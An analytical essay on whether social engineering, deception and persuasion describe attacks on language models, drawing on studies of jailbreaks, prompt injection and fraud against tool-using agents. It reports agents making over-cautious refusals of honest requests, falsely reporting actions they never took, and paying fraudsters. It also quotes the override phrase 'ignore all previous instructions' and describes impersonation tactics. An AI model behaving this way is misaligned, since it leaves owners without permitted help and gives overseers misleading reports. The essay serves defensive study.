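# Human terms for attacks on language models: social engineering, deception, persuasion and priming

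## How language models are attacked, and what a borrowed term can claim

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Companies train these programs on very large collections of writing, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Most people know the result as a chatbot. Many attacks on these systems consist of ordinary sentences, such as a claim to be someone important, a story in which the usual rules do not apply, or a small request followed by a larger one.

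Such attacks resemble things people do to each other, so researchers and attackers describe them with borrowed terms, words defined for human targets and applied here to models. These terms include social engineering (getting past an organisation's security by manipulating the people who work there), deception, persuasion and priming (in psychology, the effect of what a person has just seen or heard on what they do next). Researchers disagree about how much the terms explain. Some hold that they help predict which attacks will work, while others object that using them is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how text reaches a model, because a model receives an attack in a form that no human victim does.

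### One stream of text

A model with only basic training continues whatever text it receives, so given half a sentence, it supplies a likely second half. Developers add conversation on top of this with a chat template, which is a short piece of code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method of that name, describes how the template turns a list of messages into "a single flat token sequence", where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a paper on testing these templates for weaknesses, describes two of their parts. System messages are fixed instructions about the model's task and limits, and delimiters are marker strings that show where one message ends and the next begins.

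Some of the markers are role tags, which indicate whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Suppose a travel company runs an assistant with written instructions to discuss only travel. A customer asks for a summary of a hotel's web page, and the software fetches the page. The model then processes a single sequence of tokens: a tag and the company's instructions, a tag and the customer's request, a tag and the page's text, and a final tag after which the model's answer begins.

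OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes five roles. "System" marks OpenAI's own messages, "developer" those of the business building an application, "user" those of the person typing, "assistant" the model's output, and "tool" the results from a program such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions from different sources conflict, a chain of command settles which one prevails. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions inside them unless someone higher up has delegated authority to that text. In the travel example, the model can use the room prices on the hotel's page but should ignore an instruction there to change the subject. *Prompt Injection as Role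 Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says more bluntly that the model should incorporate tool text and never obey it.

A role tag is weaker evidence of who wrote a text than it seems. The application sets the tag, which records the channel the text came through and may not identify its author. If a customer pastes a stranger's article into the chat box, the article gets the user tag. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a "catch-all" for data, and lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

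The model's architecture does not enforce the ranking either. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no built-in line between instructions and data. The tags are tokens too. They influence the prediction because of training, and the strength of that influence in a given model has to be measured. By contrast, a user who lacks permission to open an ordinary computer file cannot open it, whatever they write.

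### How a model comes to refuse

Models also learn to refuse through training. Developers typically train the model on example conversations in which the assistant declines certain requests. People or other models then compare alternative answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests, but no internal list of forbidden requests to check a prompt against, so a request it refuses in one wording may succeed in another. Companies may also run separate filters alongside the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*.

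In the same document, OpenAI sets out the refusals that matter most in its "root" rules, which no message can override. These are mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm to people, breaking the law, and undermining the chain of command. Outside these limits, the company wants few refusals. Text of lower authority should not change how the model interprets a higher rule, whether that text is a flat command, a moral appeal claiming that lives are at stake, or a clever argument about what the rule really means. Similar guidance could appear in a bank's handbook for new staff.

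### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the full text of an imaginary picture book, *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*. The assistant should decline, out of respect for the author's rights, and offer a summary. A prompt that got the model to produce the full text anyway would be a jailbreak.

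Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs a mathematics tutor to give hints but never the full solution, and a pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should reply with another hint. If it solves the problem instead, the injection has succeeded, even though the answer is harmless and models are normally allowed to solve school equations.

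Prompt injection is indirect when the injected text is in something the model processes for someone other than the attacker, such as a web page, an email or a file. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and never interacts with the model directly, and the recruiter doesn't know the line exists.

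Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as a prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a source with more authority, such as a system prompt. They note that jailbreaking as a whole is broader.

An attack on an agent can do more harm than the recruiter's one bad interview. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send email, open web pages or run code. It works in a loop: the model writes a request to a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the stream under a tool tag, and the model runs again on the longer stream. Each turn of the loop can bring in text from strangers and end in an action that, OpenAI warns, may be difficult or impossible to reverse. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line asks the assistant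 to search the user's mail for identity numbers and forward them to an outside address. The assistant should write the summary, point out the odd request and wait. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Attacks can also affect physical equipment. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which an email invitation was enough to locate a person, extract data and switch on a boiler.

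### How attackers describe what they do

People were describing attacks on language models in human terms almost as soon as chatbots reached the public. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included machine learning engineers, academics, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers invited participants to share their screens and attack a model live, and collected 1,603 minutes of video. They used grounded theory, in which researchers begin without a hypothesis, label passages of the interviews and build categories from the labels. They identified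 12 strategies and 35 techniques from more than 2,000 labelled passages.

One of the 12 strategies is "persuasion & manipulation", which the study places under rhetoric and compares to the ways one might convince a human. It has three techniques. In distraction, the attacker wraps the unwelcome request in an unrelated task, such as a translation. In escalating, the attacker starts with a small request and asks for slightly more at every turn. In reverse psychology, the attacker poses as the one trying to do the right thing. One participant described attacking a model as writing directions for a diligent person with perhaps a high-school education who may not ask any questions. The participant used this picture to decide what to type and, when the output disappointed, what to rewrite.

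The researchers named the strategies, while the names of the techniques came mostly from the participants, so the word "persuasion" in the taxonomy is partly the researchers' own label. But the participants also chose, on their own, to speak of "convincing" or "tricking" a model. Developers also use human terms. OpenAI, for example, asks the assistant to push back on bad requests as "a conscientious employee" would.

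However, human terms covered only part of what the 28 people did. Other techniques in the taxonomy relied on computer code, unusual encodings of text, strings that mark the end of a message, or regenerating the answer until a different one appeared. People don't use these techniques to manipulate each other. When Inie and colleagues collected the participants' metaphors, the most common pictured the model as a fortress, with walls and guards to get past, and the next most common as an object to push around. Others pictured it as a captive or servant, or as a cake with morality "baked into" it. One participant liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models", provided one could "gloss over the anthropomorphization".

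The study is good evidence of how attackers talked and what they tried, but it did not measure how often any technique succeeded. It describes itself as a snapshot and notes that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. According to the study, many successful attacks "resemble manipulation and social engineering". This is only a claim of resemblance, and people who use the same words often mean much more.

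### Four claims behind one word

In an invented case, a firm uses an agent to handle routine correspondence, with access to its email and shared files. An outsider emails to ask for a copy of the supplier list, falsely claiming that the agent is "already authorised" to share it. The agent sends the list, and a newspaper reports that the attacker socially engineered the firm's AI. The reporter could be making any of four claims.

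The text claim is that an attack on a model reads like an attack on a person. Anyone can check it without running a model, by comparing the email with messages that fraudsters have sent to office workers. The claim looks sound here, since falsely assuring someone that permission already exists is a familiar trick. It would be just as sound if the agent had filed the email and done nothing.

The response claim is that models and people react in similar ways to the same change in wording. To test it, an experimenter would write the email with and without the assurance, send each version many times to the agent and to a sample of office staff, and compare the compliance rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the target does what the sender asks. If the assurance raised the rate from 10 to 30 per cent among the staff and from 5 to 25 per cent for the agent, the result would support the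 response claim for that phrase and that model. If the agent instead sent the list equally often with and without the assurance, the attack would still have worked, but the assurance would have contributed nothing. The agent might act on any request in its inbox. A successful attack is therefore poor evidence for the response claim until someone has also tested it without the part that resembles a human confidence trick.

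The mechanism claim is that the reaction has the same kind of cause in models as in people. A clerk who sends the list may believe that a manager has approved it, or may have doubts but find it awkward to ask. The agent may comply because the assurance resembles passages that came before helpful answers in the training text, because the model processes the email as if it were a message from its user, or because some internal state does for the model roughly what belief does for the clerk. The compliance rates imagined above are consistent with all of these explanations. Telling them apart requires other experiments, such as keeping the sentence but changing the tag it arrives under, or measuring activity inside the model while it processes the email.

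The defence claim is that what protects people, or the organisations they work for, also protects models. The firm could warn its clerks about false assurances, require a second person's approval before any file leaves the building, or store the supplier list where the correspondence clerk cannot open it. Each measure has a counterpart for the agent. A warning becomes a line in the developer's instructions, and its value depends on how strongly that line affects the model's output, which is uncertain. Restricting access avoids this uncertainty because an agent that cannot open the list cannot send it, however the email is worded and whatever happens inside the model.

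That last measure shows that the defence claim can hold even if the mechanism claim is false, and the other claims can also hold separately. The text claim holds alone when a model ignores an email that would have fooled a clerk. The response claim can hold without the text claim, since clerks and models might both comply more often with a request at the end of a long message than with one in the middle, even if the message doesn't resemble a con. A clerk and a model could also share a mechanism that registers the sender's apparent authority, yet respond differently because refusal training keeps the model from acting on it. All three of these claims could be true of an attack while a human defence still fails against it. A clerk who has caught one false email is warier of the next, but an attacker can often keep starting new conversations with a model that retains nothing of the earlier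 attempts.

### Hesse on the parts of an analogy

Calling the email social engineering draws an analogy between a clerk and a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of analogies into three parts, using the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy is what the two are known to share, such as having mass. The negative analogy is what they are known not to share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy covers what is not yet known either way, such as whether molecules scatter off each other as balls do. This third part leads to research because it raises questions and suggests hypotheses.

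The positive analogy includes the email's wording and the fact that both the clerk and the agent have access that the sender lacks. The negative analogy includes two ways the agent differs from the clerk. The agent receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's message in a single stream of tokens, where they differ only in their tags and content, and the same model can be run again on the same email from an identical starting point. Whether the words "already authorised" make the agent more likely to comply, and why, belongs to the neutral analogy until someone tests it on the model in question.

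Counting similarities can't settle the neutral part, because a real similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines are too. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the inferred one, and required that the known differences include no essential property or cause in the familiar case. When a false assurance works on a clerk, it works partly because the clerk answers to managers who can give permission and can be displeased. If nothing in the model corresponds to this, then by Hesse's standard the likeness between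 the two emails lends almost no support to the mechanism claim, or to any defence that relies on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal requirement too strict, since a strong correlation can make an analogy worth pursuing before anyone knows the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. The laboratory fluid was also attracted by pointed metal, and Franklin thought lightning probably would be too, though he knew of no causal connection between this property and the other twelve. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A different analogy misled nineteenth-century physicists, who compared the lines in the spectrum of a glowing gas to the notes of a tuning fork. They spent years looking for the frequency patterns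 of a vibrating fork, but quantum theory later showed that the lines have an entirely different explanation.

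## Social engineering: treating the model as an employee who can be tricked

In the invented case of the supplier list, a newspaper reported that an outsider had socially engineered a firm's agent. Some definitions of social engineering apply only to people, and under those the reporter used the term incorrectly.

### What the definitions require of a target

*Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023) defines social engineering as getting past digital security by exploiting "human vulnerabilities" through social contact, with or without technical methods. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) also treats human vulnerability as what attackers exploit, and lists influence, persuasion, deception and manipulation among their methods. Taken literally, this wording excludes language models as targets, even when the message closely resembles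 one that would fool a clerk.

*Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) reports that attacks often succeed by drawing the target into "the peripheral processing route". This is a psychological term for judging a message by surface cues, such as the sender's apparent rank, without weighing its content. The explanation assumes that the target has at least two ways of handling a message, so the mechanism claim depends partly on whether a model has anything comparable. *Sorry* (2018), a paper on deception by malware, describes resistance as questioning what another person claims is real. How likely people are to do this depends on what they have learned and on social norms, since refusing a caller can seem rude. This description assumes that the target can doubt someone and feels some pressure not to.

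*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents under attack, gives a looser definition. It describes social engineering as manipulating targets into actions through impersonation, exploitation of trust and psychological pressure. Its formal version for agents requires only three things: an agent that can use tools on a user's behalf, an attacker who can reach it only by sending messages from outside, and a loss of money or sensitive information. The firm's case meets all three conditions. Under this definition the reporter was right, but the report covered only what the attacker did and what the firm lost, not whether the agent reacted as a clerk would, or for the same reasons.

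The concept of social engineering was already becoming less precise before chatbots arrived. Wang, Zhu and Sun (2021), in *The Concept Evolution Analysis of Social Engineering*, found that security researchers defined it inconsistently and that its meaning grew vaguer and broader as it spread.

### A term that came from politics

Security researchers had themselves borrowed the term. In the early twentieth century, a "social engineer" was someone who proposed to apply science to improving society. Gehl and Lawson's *Masters of Crowds* describes three groups who used the label. Social reformers such as Edwin Earp, a professor of Christian sociology who published *The Social Engineer* in 1911, wanted to remove the causes of poverty. Followers of the management theorist Frederick Taylor wanted to make factory workers efficient. Public relations specialists wanted to shape opinion through the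 new mass media, and one of them, Edward Bernays, called the profession "a broad social-engineering process". All three groups gained prestige from engineers' success in building bridges and sewers.

The hacker's sense came later. InfoconDB's *A History of Social Engineering* (2020), a summary of a conference talk, dates it to the phone phreaks of the 1970s, who explored and exploited the telephone network. They found it was often easier to ask an employee for access than to break in. By the 2000s, security firms were selling the same practice as a service that included systematic research on the target and written reports.

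In a 2018 history of social engineering, Hatfield argued that the term's political and hacking senses share three ideas. In epistemic asymmetry, one party knows things that the other does not. In technocratic dominance, the better-informed party uses technical knowledge to control the other. In teleological replacement, the target ends up serving the controller's purposes instead of their own.

Teleological replacement applies to models most easily. In 2023 the security researcher Nathan Hamiel defined prompt injection as redirecting a model from its intended task to one "of an attacker's choosing". The intended task belongs to the user or the firm, much as a clerk's duties belong to the employer, so the term applies whether or not the model has purposes of its own. Epistemic asymmetry applies less well. The outsider who wrote to the firm's agent knew that nobody had authorised the request,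 and the agent could not determine this from the email. But on most other subjects, a current model has far more information available than its attacker.

### From call centres to applications

The comparison with social engineering is nearly as old as the term prompt injection. Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, a short comment on early posts about the problem by the programmer Simon Willison, compared prompt injection to attacks on "real, living people" and suggested it might spread as companies gave call-centre work to software.

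Hamiel, who leads research at the firm Kudelski Security, moved towards comparing prompt injection to social engineering over several months. In May 2023, *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (Hamiel, 2023) still likened prompt injection "in some ways" to older attacks on databases and websites. But it also described a language model as having a single interface and an unlimited number of undocumented protocols. Developers can list and check the few fixed forms of input that an ordinary program accepts, but a model accepts anything people can write, so they may launch a product without knowing all the ways to attack it. That October, Hamiel's second post, "Prompt Injection is Social Engineering Applied to Applications", drew the parallel explicitly, on the grounds that social engineers also have many ways to begin an attack and can adapt each one to the situation.

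In January 2024, Tim Kellogg's *Application Phishing* proposed calling prompt injection "application phishing". Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords, money or access, and Kellogg pointed out that nobody calls it "email injection", even though the attacker puts words into an email. The name "prompt injection" reminds programmers of a database attack that they can prevent by cleaning the input, and Kellogg feared that beginners would try the same remedy on a model, where it does not work. Kellogg expected the new name to lead them to think of the model as an employee "susceptible to phishing attacks" and to restrict its access. The case for the human term therefore depends mainly on whether it leads programmers to better defences.

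OpenAI uses the comparison in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026). It reports that early attacks could be as simple as adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to follow such commands, attackers added elements of social engineering, and OpenAI now finds that the most effective attacks resemble social engineering more than they resemble plain overrides.

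### The argument from the employee

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for the employer but spends the day reading messages from outsiders. One customer may falsely report that a refund never arrived, and another may threaten harm unless the company pays. The employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will sometimes mislead the worker anyway, so software caps the refunds a worker can issue and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI calls this arrangement of employer, worker and outsider a "three-actor system".

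Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attack on an agent is language addressed to something that holds authority on another's behalf.
2. Nobody can reliably tell this language from a legitimate request.
3. Organisations protect human workers in this position by limiting what they can do.
4. Developers should therefore limit agents in the same way.

The description of the attack in step 1 fits agents much better than chatbots. An agent that can send email or spend money holds authority that a user or firm has lent to it, while a chatbot without tools has no such authority. When a user coaxes a chatbot into writing something it should refuse, there are only two parties, and the "customer" is also the attacker. There is no equivalent of a cap on refunds in that case, because any harm is in the text itself. The argument therefore applies to prompt injection against agents and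 is little help with jailbreaks.

For step 2, OpenAI gives the example of an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attacker sent an email disguised as a follow-up about a company restructuring. Among routine office tasks, the email assured the assistant that it was authorised to pass on an employee's details. In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time when the user had asked for thorough research into the day's emails about new employees. The assurance closely resembles the one in the invented supplier-list email, but OpenAI gives no success rate for the same email without it, so the figure doesn't show how much the assurance contributed.

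Many companies place a filter in front of the model to sort incoming text into safe and malicious. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because the task becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context. This is a good reason to doubt filters that judge a message by its text alone. But a clerk who receives an odd request can phone the manager, which may expose even a perfectly written fake, and an agent with a contact list can do the same. Step 2 is therefore plausible when the agent can only read the message, but much weaker when it can also check the request with someone.

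The claim in step 3 is true but incomplete, since organisations also choose, train and supervise their staff and rely on habits that people bring to work. Limits on access still deserve the emphasis because, as in the supplier-list case, they work whatever happens inside the agent.

For the same reason, developers can reach the conclusion without the comparison. Hamiel reached it in May 2023 from the fact that a model receives instructions and other input in a single stream. Hamiel advised developers to "Refrain, Restrict and Trap". Refraining means not using a model for a task that ordinary software can do, which is the only complete protection. Restricting means running the model with few permissions, isolating one application's data from another's, and limiting how many people a single attack can affect, so that an injected command might delete one person's email but not the whole company's.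 Trapping means applying fixed rules to the text that enters and leaves the model, which Hamiel thought "incredibly hard to get right". Kellogg accepted the restrictions but doubted the traps, since a task whose input is strict enough to validate probably doesn't need a language model.

Giving an AI agent the same limits as a human worker could leave it with too much power. Suppose a shop lets each support worker refund up to £50 per customer without approval. If a worker handles 60 customers a day, the shop can lose at most £3,000 a day to fraud through that worker. If an AI agent handles 20,000 conversations a day under the same rule, the possible loss is £1 million, so the agent needs a cap on its total refunds as well as on each one. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation, but the answer has to allow for the difference in volume.

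Limits can also make an agent less useful. An assistant that reads private mail and writes replies needs access to secrets and a way to send text out, which is the combination an attacker wants. Kellogg conceded that restriction may reduce what a developer can build but thought the loss worth it. A 2025 paper on agent design, which Willison discussed approvingly, argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to provide "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees". It proposes building agents with narrower jobs instead.

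### The drive-through worker

Kellogg noted that a model is in one way easier to trick than an employee, because it "never gets suspicious of repeated attempts or changing strategies". Someone in IT support who had just refused to change the chief executive's password would be unlikely to agree if the caller came back and rephrased the request as an order for a hamburger, but a model might.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, develops the contrast with the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses, and the essay credits three layers of defence. People have instincts about tone, motive and risk, which make them especially careful about actions they cannot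 reverse. They also learn whom to trust from repeated dealings with others, helped by emotions such as anger and gratitude. Finally, the restaurant trains its staff in procedures, approvals and whom to ask when something is unusual.

These layers let workers judge a request by what they see and hear, by who is asking, and by what is appropriate to the job. Schneier and Raghavan add that people have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. An unsure worker says so and asks the boss, while a model "will just make the call". They argue that models reduce all these kinds of context to similarities between texts, which makes them "far more gullible than people".

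The essay acknowledges that the human defences sometimes fail. In the 1990s and 2000s a man telephoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and, over long calls, convinced managers to strip-search their employees. Confidence tricksters often succeed by moving slowly, so that no single step seems out of place. A fair comparison would therefore test models and people against the same patient fraudster. The essay gives examples of both but no measurements.

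Schneier and Raghavan also sort the models' weaknesses by how hard they may be to fix. They attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, and the missing interruption reflex to an engineering deficiency. They think resisting prompt injection needs fundamental advances, and may be impossible while trusted commands and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel. If they are right, better training should reduce some of the differences between a model and a drive-through worker but leave others in place.

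### Agents against a patient fraudster

In 2026, He and colleagues published tests that bear on this prediction. They built a simulated phone and computer with more than 30 applications for payments, shopping, messaging, travel and other everyday tasks, and had an agent operate them for an imaginary owner. A second model, GPT-5.4, played a fraudster who typically posed as someone the owner trusted. The fraudster could only send messages from outside. It could not alter the agent's instructions or plant text in its tool results, so any loss had to come from the agent's own actions during the conversation.

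The researchers wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. Each task gave the fraudster a plan that typically moved from small requests to larger ones, and was set at one of four levels of difficulty. At the two lowest levels, the fraudster knew little about the owner, and the agent could check the story, for example by telephoning a relative who would deny it. At the third level, the fraudster knew private details and the agent could not reach the relatives. At the highest level, accomplices answered the agent's calls and confirmed the story.

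He and colleagues recorded five things:

- the money or information lost
- the share of checkable claims that the agent actually checked
- the turn at which it first identified the attack and kept refusing
- the attack success rate, meaning the share of tasks in which money or credentials left without permission
- the number of ungrounded action claims, in which the agent reported doing something, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it

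The figures for losses, checks and success rate came from the system logs. Another model judged the remaining two measures, and its judgments agreed fairly closely with those of human annotators.

The fraudster tricked every model in some tasks. In Chinese, GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate, 16.9 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest, 84.3 per cent. The researchers then repeated the tasks with prompt injection added. The fraudster kept up the story but also inserted blunt commands to the agent, such as to disregard its safety rules. The results for seven of the eleven models show that this raised the attack success rate for some models and lowered it for others.

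| Model | Chinese, social engineering only (%) | Chinese, injection added (%) | English, social engineering only (%) | English, injection added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | 42.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 72.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 27.5 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 23.8 |
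| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

GPT-6 became much more vulnerable when the injected commands were present, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 became less vulnerable. He and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 detects the commands and treats the whole conversation more defensively. They conclude that resistance to social engineering and to technical attacks are "two orthogonal capability dimensions", meaning that a model's strength in one does not indicate its strength in the other.

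The split looks real. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and GLM-5 all had lower success rates with injection in both languages, although Gemini's drop in Chinese is small enough to be chance. But "orthogonal" is too strong, because the two Chinese success rates have a correlation of about 0.65 across the eleven models, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation is expected because both conditions include the fraudster's story. To separate the two abilities, the researchers would also have had to test the injected commands without the story, which they did not do.

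The injection results are evidence against treating prompt injection as simply another name for social engineering. A bank clerk would presumably become suspicious if someone posing as the clerk's mother suddenly ordered the clerk to ignore all safety rules. Opus 4.6 responded somewhat as that clerk might, but GPT-5.4 sent money or credentials in more than two-thirds of the Chinese tasks. The injected commands also ended many frauds early. Qwen3-8B's average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 per task, even though the fraud success rate hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to the agent either paying a small sum quickly or refusing outright, before the fraudster reached the larger demands.

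### Which differences remain

Kellogg's remark that a model never grows suspicious is now too sweeping. The behaviour of Opus 4.6 suggests that one suspicious passage can change how a model handles the rest of a conversation. But suspicion usually comes late, if at all. On average, the agents first recognised the attack and held to a refusal at about turn 38, counting undetected attacks as lasting to the final turn. He and colleagues found that agents often judged each request separately, without adding up the risk. In one Chinese transcript, GLM-5 sent ¥500, ¥1,500 and then ¥3,000 to a fraudster posing as the owner's mother. When the "mother" supplied a link for connecting a payment account, the agent declined because the page looked unsafe, but it still trusted the sender and promised to keep sending money directly.

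The difference Kellogg described still holds from one conversation to the next when a model keeps no record of earlier attempts. The study probably understates how much this matters, because its simulated fraudster gave up after five refusals in a row, whereas a real one could start again with a new story.

Agents also still seldom check suspicious requests with someone else. Under their standard instructions, they "MUST verify" such requests through an independent channel, yet in the Chinese tasks they checked on average only about 14.5 per cent of the claims they could have checked. Checking mattered, since attacks succeeded far more often once the relatives became unreachable. But it did not help in an English task with accomplices, where a version of DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, received false confirmation from each, and sent $6,550 in six payments. People have lost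 money in the same way, and a cap on transfers would have protected the owner in either case.

GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 resisted plain social engineering best, but GPT-5.4 seems to have done so largely by refusing requests in general. He and colleagues also gave most of the models honest requests from the owner's real contacts. GPT-5.4 refused 45 per cent of those in Chinese, even though it could have confirmed them by checking, and completed only 27.5 per cent. Adding five safety rules to its instructions cut the success rate of attacks in Chinese from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, but raised refusals of honest requests to 55 per cent.

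The researchers improved the balance by training Qwen3-8B with rewards for checking claims and carrying out honest requests, and penalties for risky actions such as transfers made under attack. The success rate of attacks in Chinese fell from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent. The trained model completed 87.5 per cent of honest requests and checked first in most of those cases, whereas the original completed them all but rarely checked. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's view that models' failure to stop and ask is an engineering problem. However, the trained model still failed in 51.3 per cent of the Chinese tasks with injection added.

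The ungrounded action claims have no close parallel in the drive-through comparison. Opus 4.6 made 195 of them in the 160 plain Chinese tasks. A worker may lie about having called the police, but usually to avoid blame or effort, and nothing in the study suggests the agents had such a motive. These claims also make the success rates harder to interpret. An agent that tells the fraudster it has sent the money, without sending it, counts as having resisted the attack. The owner loses no money, but this is little evidence that the agent recognized the fraud.

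Schneier and Raghavan's claim that models are far more gullible than people remains untested here, because He and colleagues did not put human assistants through the same conversations. In workplace scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31.7 per cent of Chinese tasks and 65.0 per cent of English ones. The researchers wrote the two sets separately to suit each culture, so the stories differed as well as the language.

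### Testing particular tactics

If social engineering is a good description of these attacks, the tactics that fraudsters use on people should make models comply more often, and some tactics should work better than others. Cohen and Heverin tried to rank four of these tactics in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Psychological Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, a paper for a 2025 conference on cyber warfare. Two small models, ChatGPT-4o mini and Google's Gemma-7b-it, had refused plain requests for ten kinds of malicious material, such as phishing emails. Cohen and Heverin then wrote 11 prompts, each using a tactic from the literature on social engineering, and used each one to request all ten kinds of material from both models, for a total of 220 tests.

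Impersonation, in which the user claimed a role such as head of security, worked in 74 per cent of tests. Quid pro quo, an offer to exchange favours, worked in 70 per cent, persuasion in 50 per cent and incentives in 35 per cent. Cohen and Heverin contradict their own figures in their discussion, where they rank persuasion second, ahead of quid pro quo.

The order of those two hardly matters, because each tactic was tested with a single prompt. One worked 14 times out of 20. The persuasion prompt worked 10 times out of 20, with eight successes in ten tries on one model and two in ten on the other. Impersonation was tested more thoroughly, with five prompts, but several of them also gave a harmless purpose, such as testing whether staff could recognise a phishing email. A model might comply because of the claimed job or because the stated purpose made the request look legitimate. Testing each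 without the other would separate these explanations.

Cohen and Heverin call their study exploratory, and it shows that wording can turn a refusal into compliance. They suggest that the success of impersonation means deceiving models is similar to manipulating humans. That would be a response claim, but they tested only models. Their prompts also have a user asking a chatbot for text, so they leave out the delegated authority that the employee argument depends on.

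He and colleagues came closer to testing the fraudster's skill in that setting. They had three language models write attack tasks and ran them against Qwen3-8B. The best set succeeded 31.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the tasks that people had written with the anti-fraud specialists. In the models' tasks, the fraudster demanded unrealistic sums without building up to them, mentioned details that did not exist in the owner's records, and made little emotional appeal. People would probably notice these faults too. Because the two sets differed in all these ways at once, the results do not show which of the fraudster's skills accounted for the gap.

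## Deception: whether a machine can be deceived

Attackers speak of "tricking" a model, and one of the standard definitions of social engineering lists deception among its methods. "Deceive" is more specific than "attack" or "manipulate" because it describes a change in the target. An outsider can try to deceive anything, but succeeds only if the target comes to believe something false. Anyone who reports that the firm's agent was deceived into sending the supplier list is therefore claiming, intentionally or not, that the attack worked by giving the agent a false belief.

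### What deceiving requires

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains why many philosophers find this too broad. Under this definition, a light that makes a white object look red could count as deceiving someone. So could a person who causes a false belief by accident. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition excludes both cases because it requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

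On this definition, a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. A person can also deceive without words, for example by wearing a wedding ring or a police uniform. The target can be anything capable of having beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. The definition therefore applies more easily to machines than the definitions of social engineering that mention human vulnerabilities, but it still excludes any machine that has no beliefs.

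Philosophers dispute most of the rest. Some also count cases in which the deceiver sustains a false belief that the target would otherwise have lost. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan included making someone lose a true belief, or preventing them from gaining one, and they allowed deception to be unintentional. Critics reply that ignorance differs from error, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. All of these versions define deception by what happens to the target's beliefs, so choosing among them won't settle whether a vending machine can be deceived.

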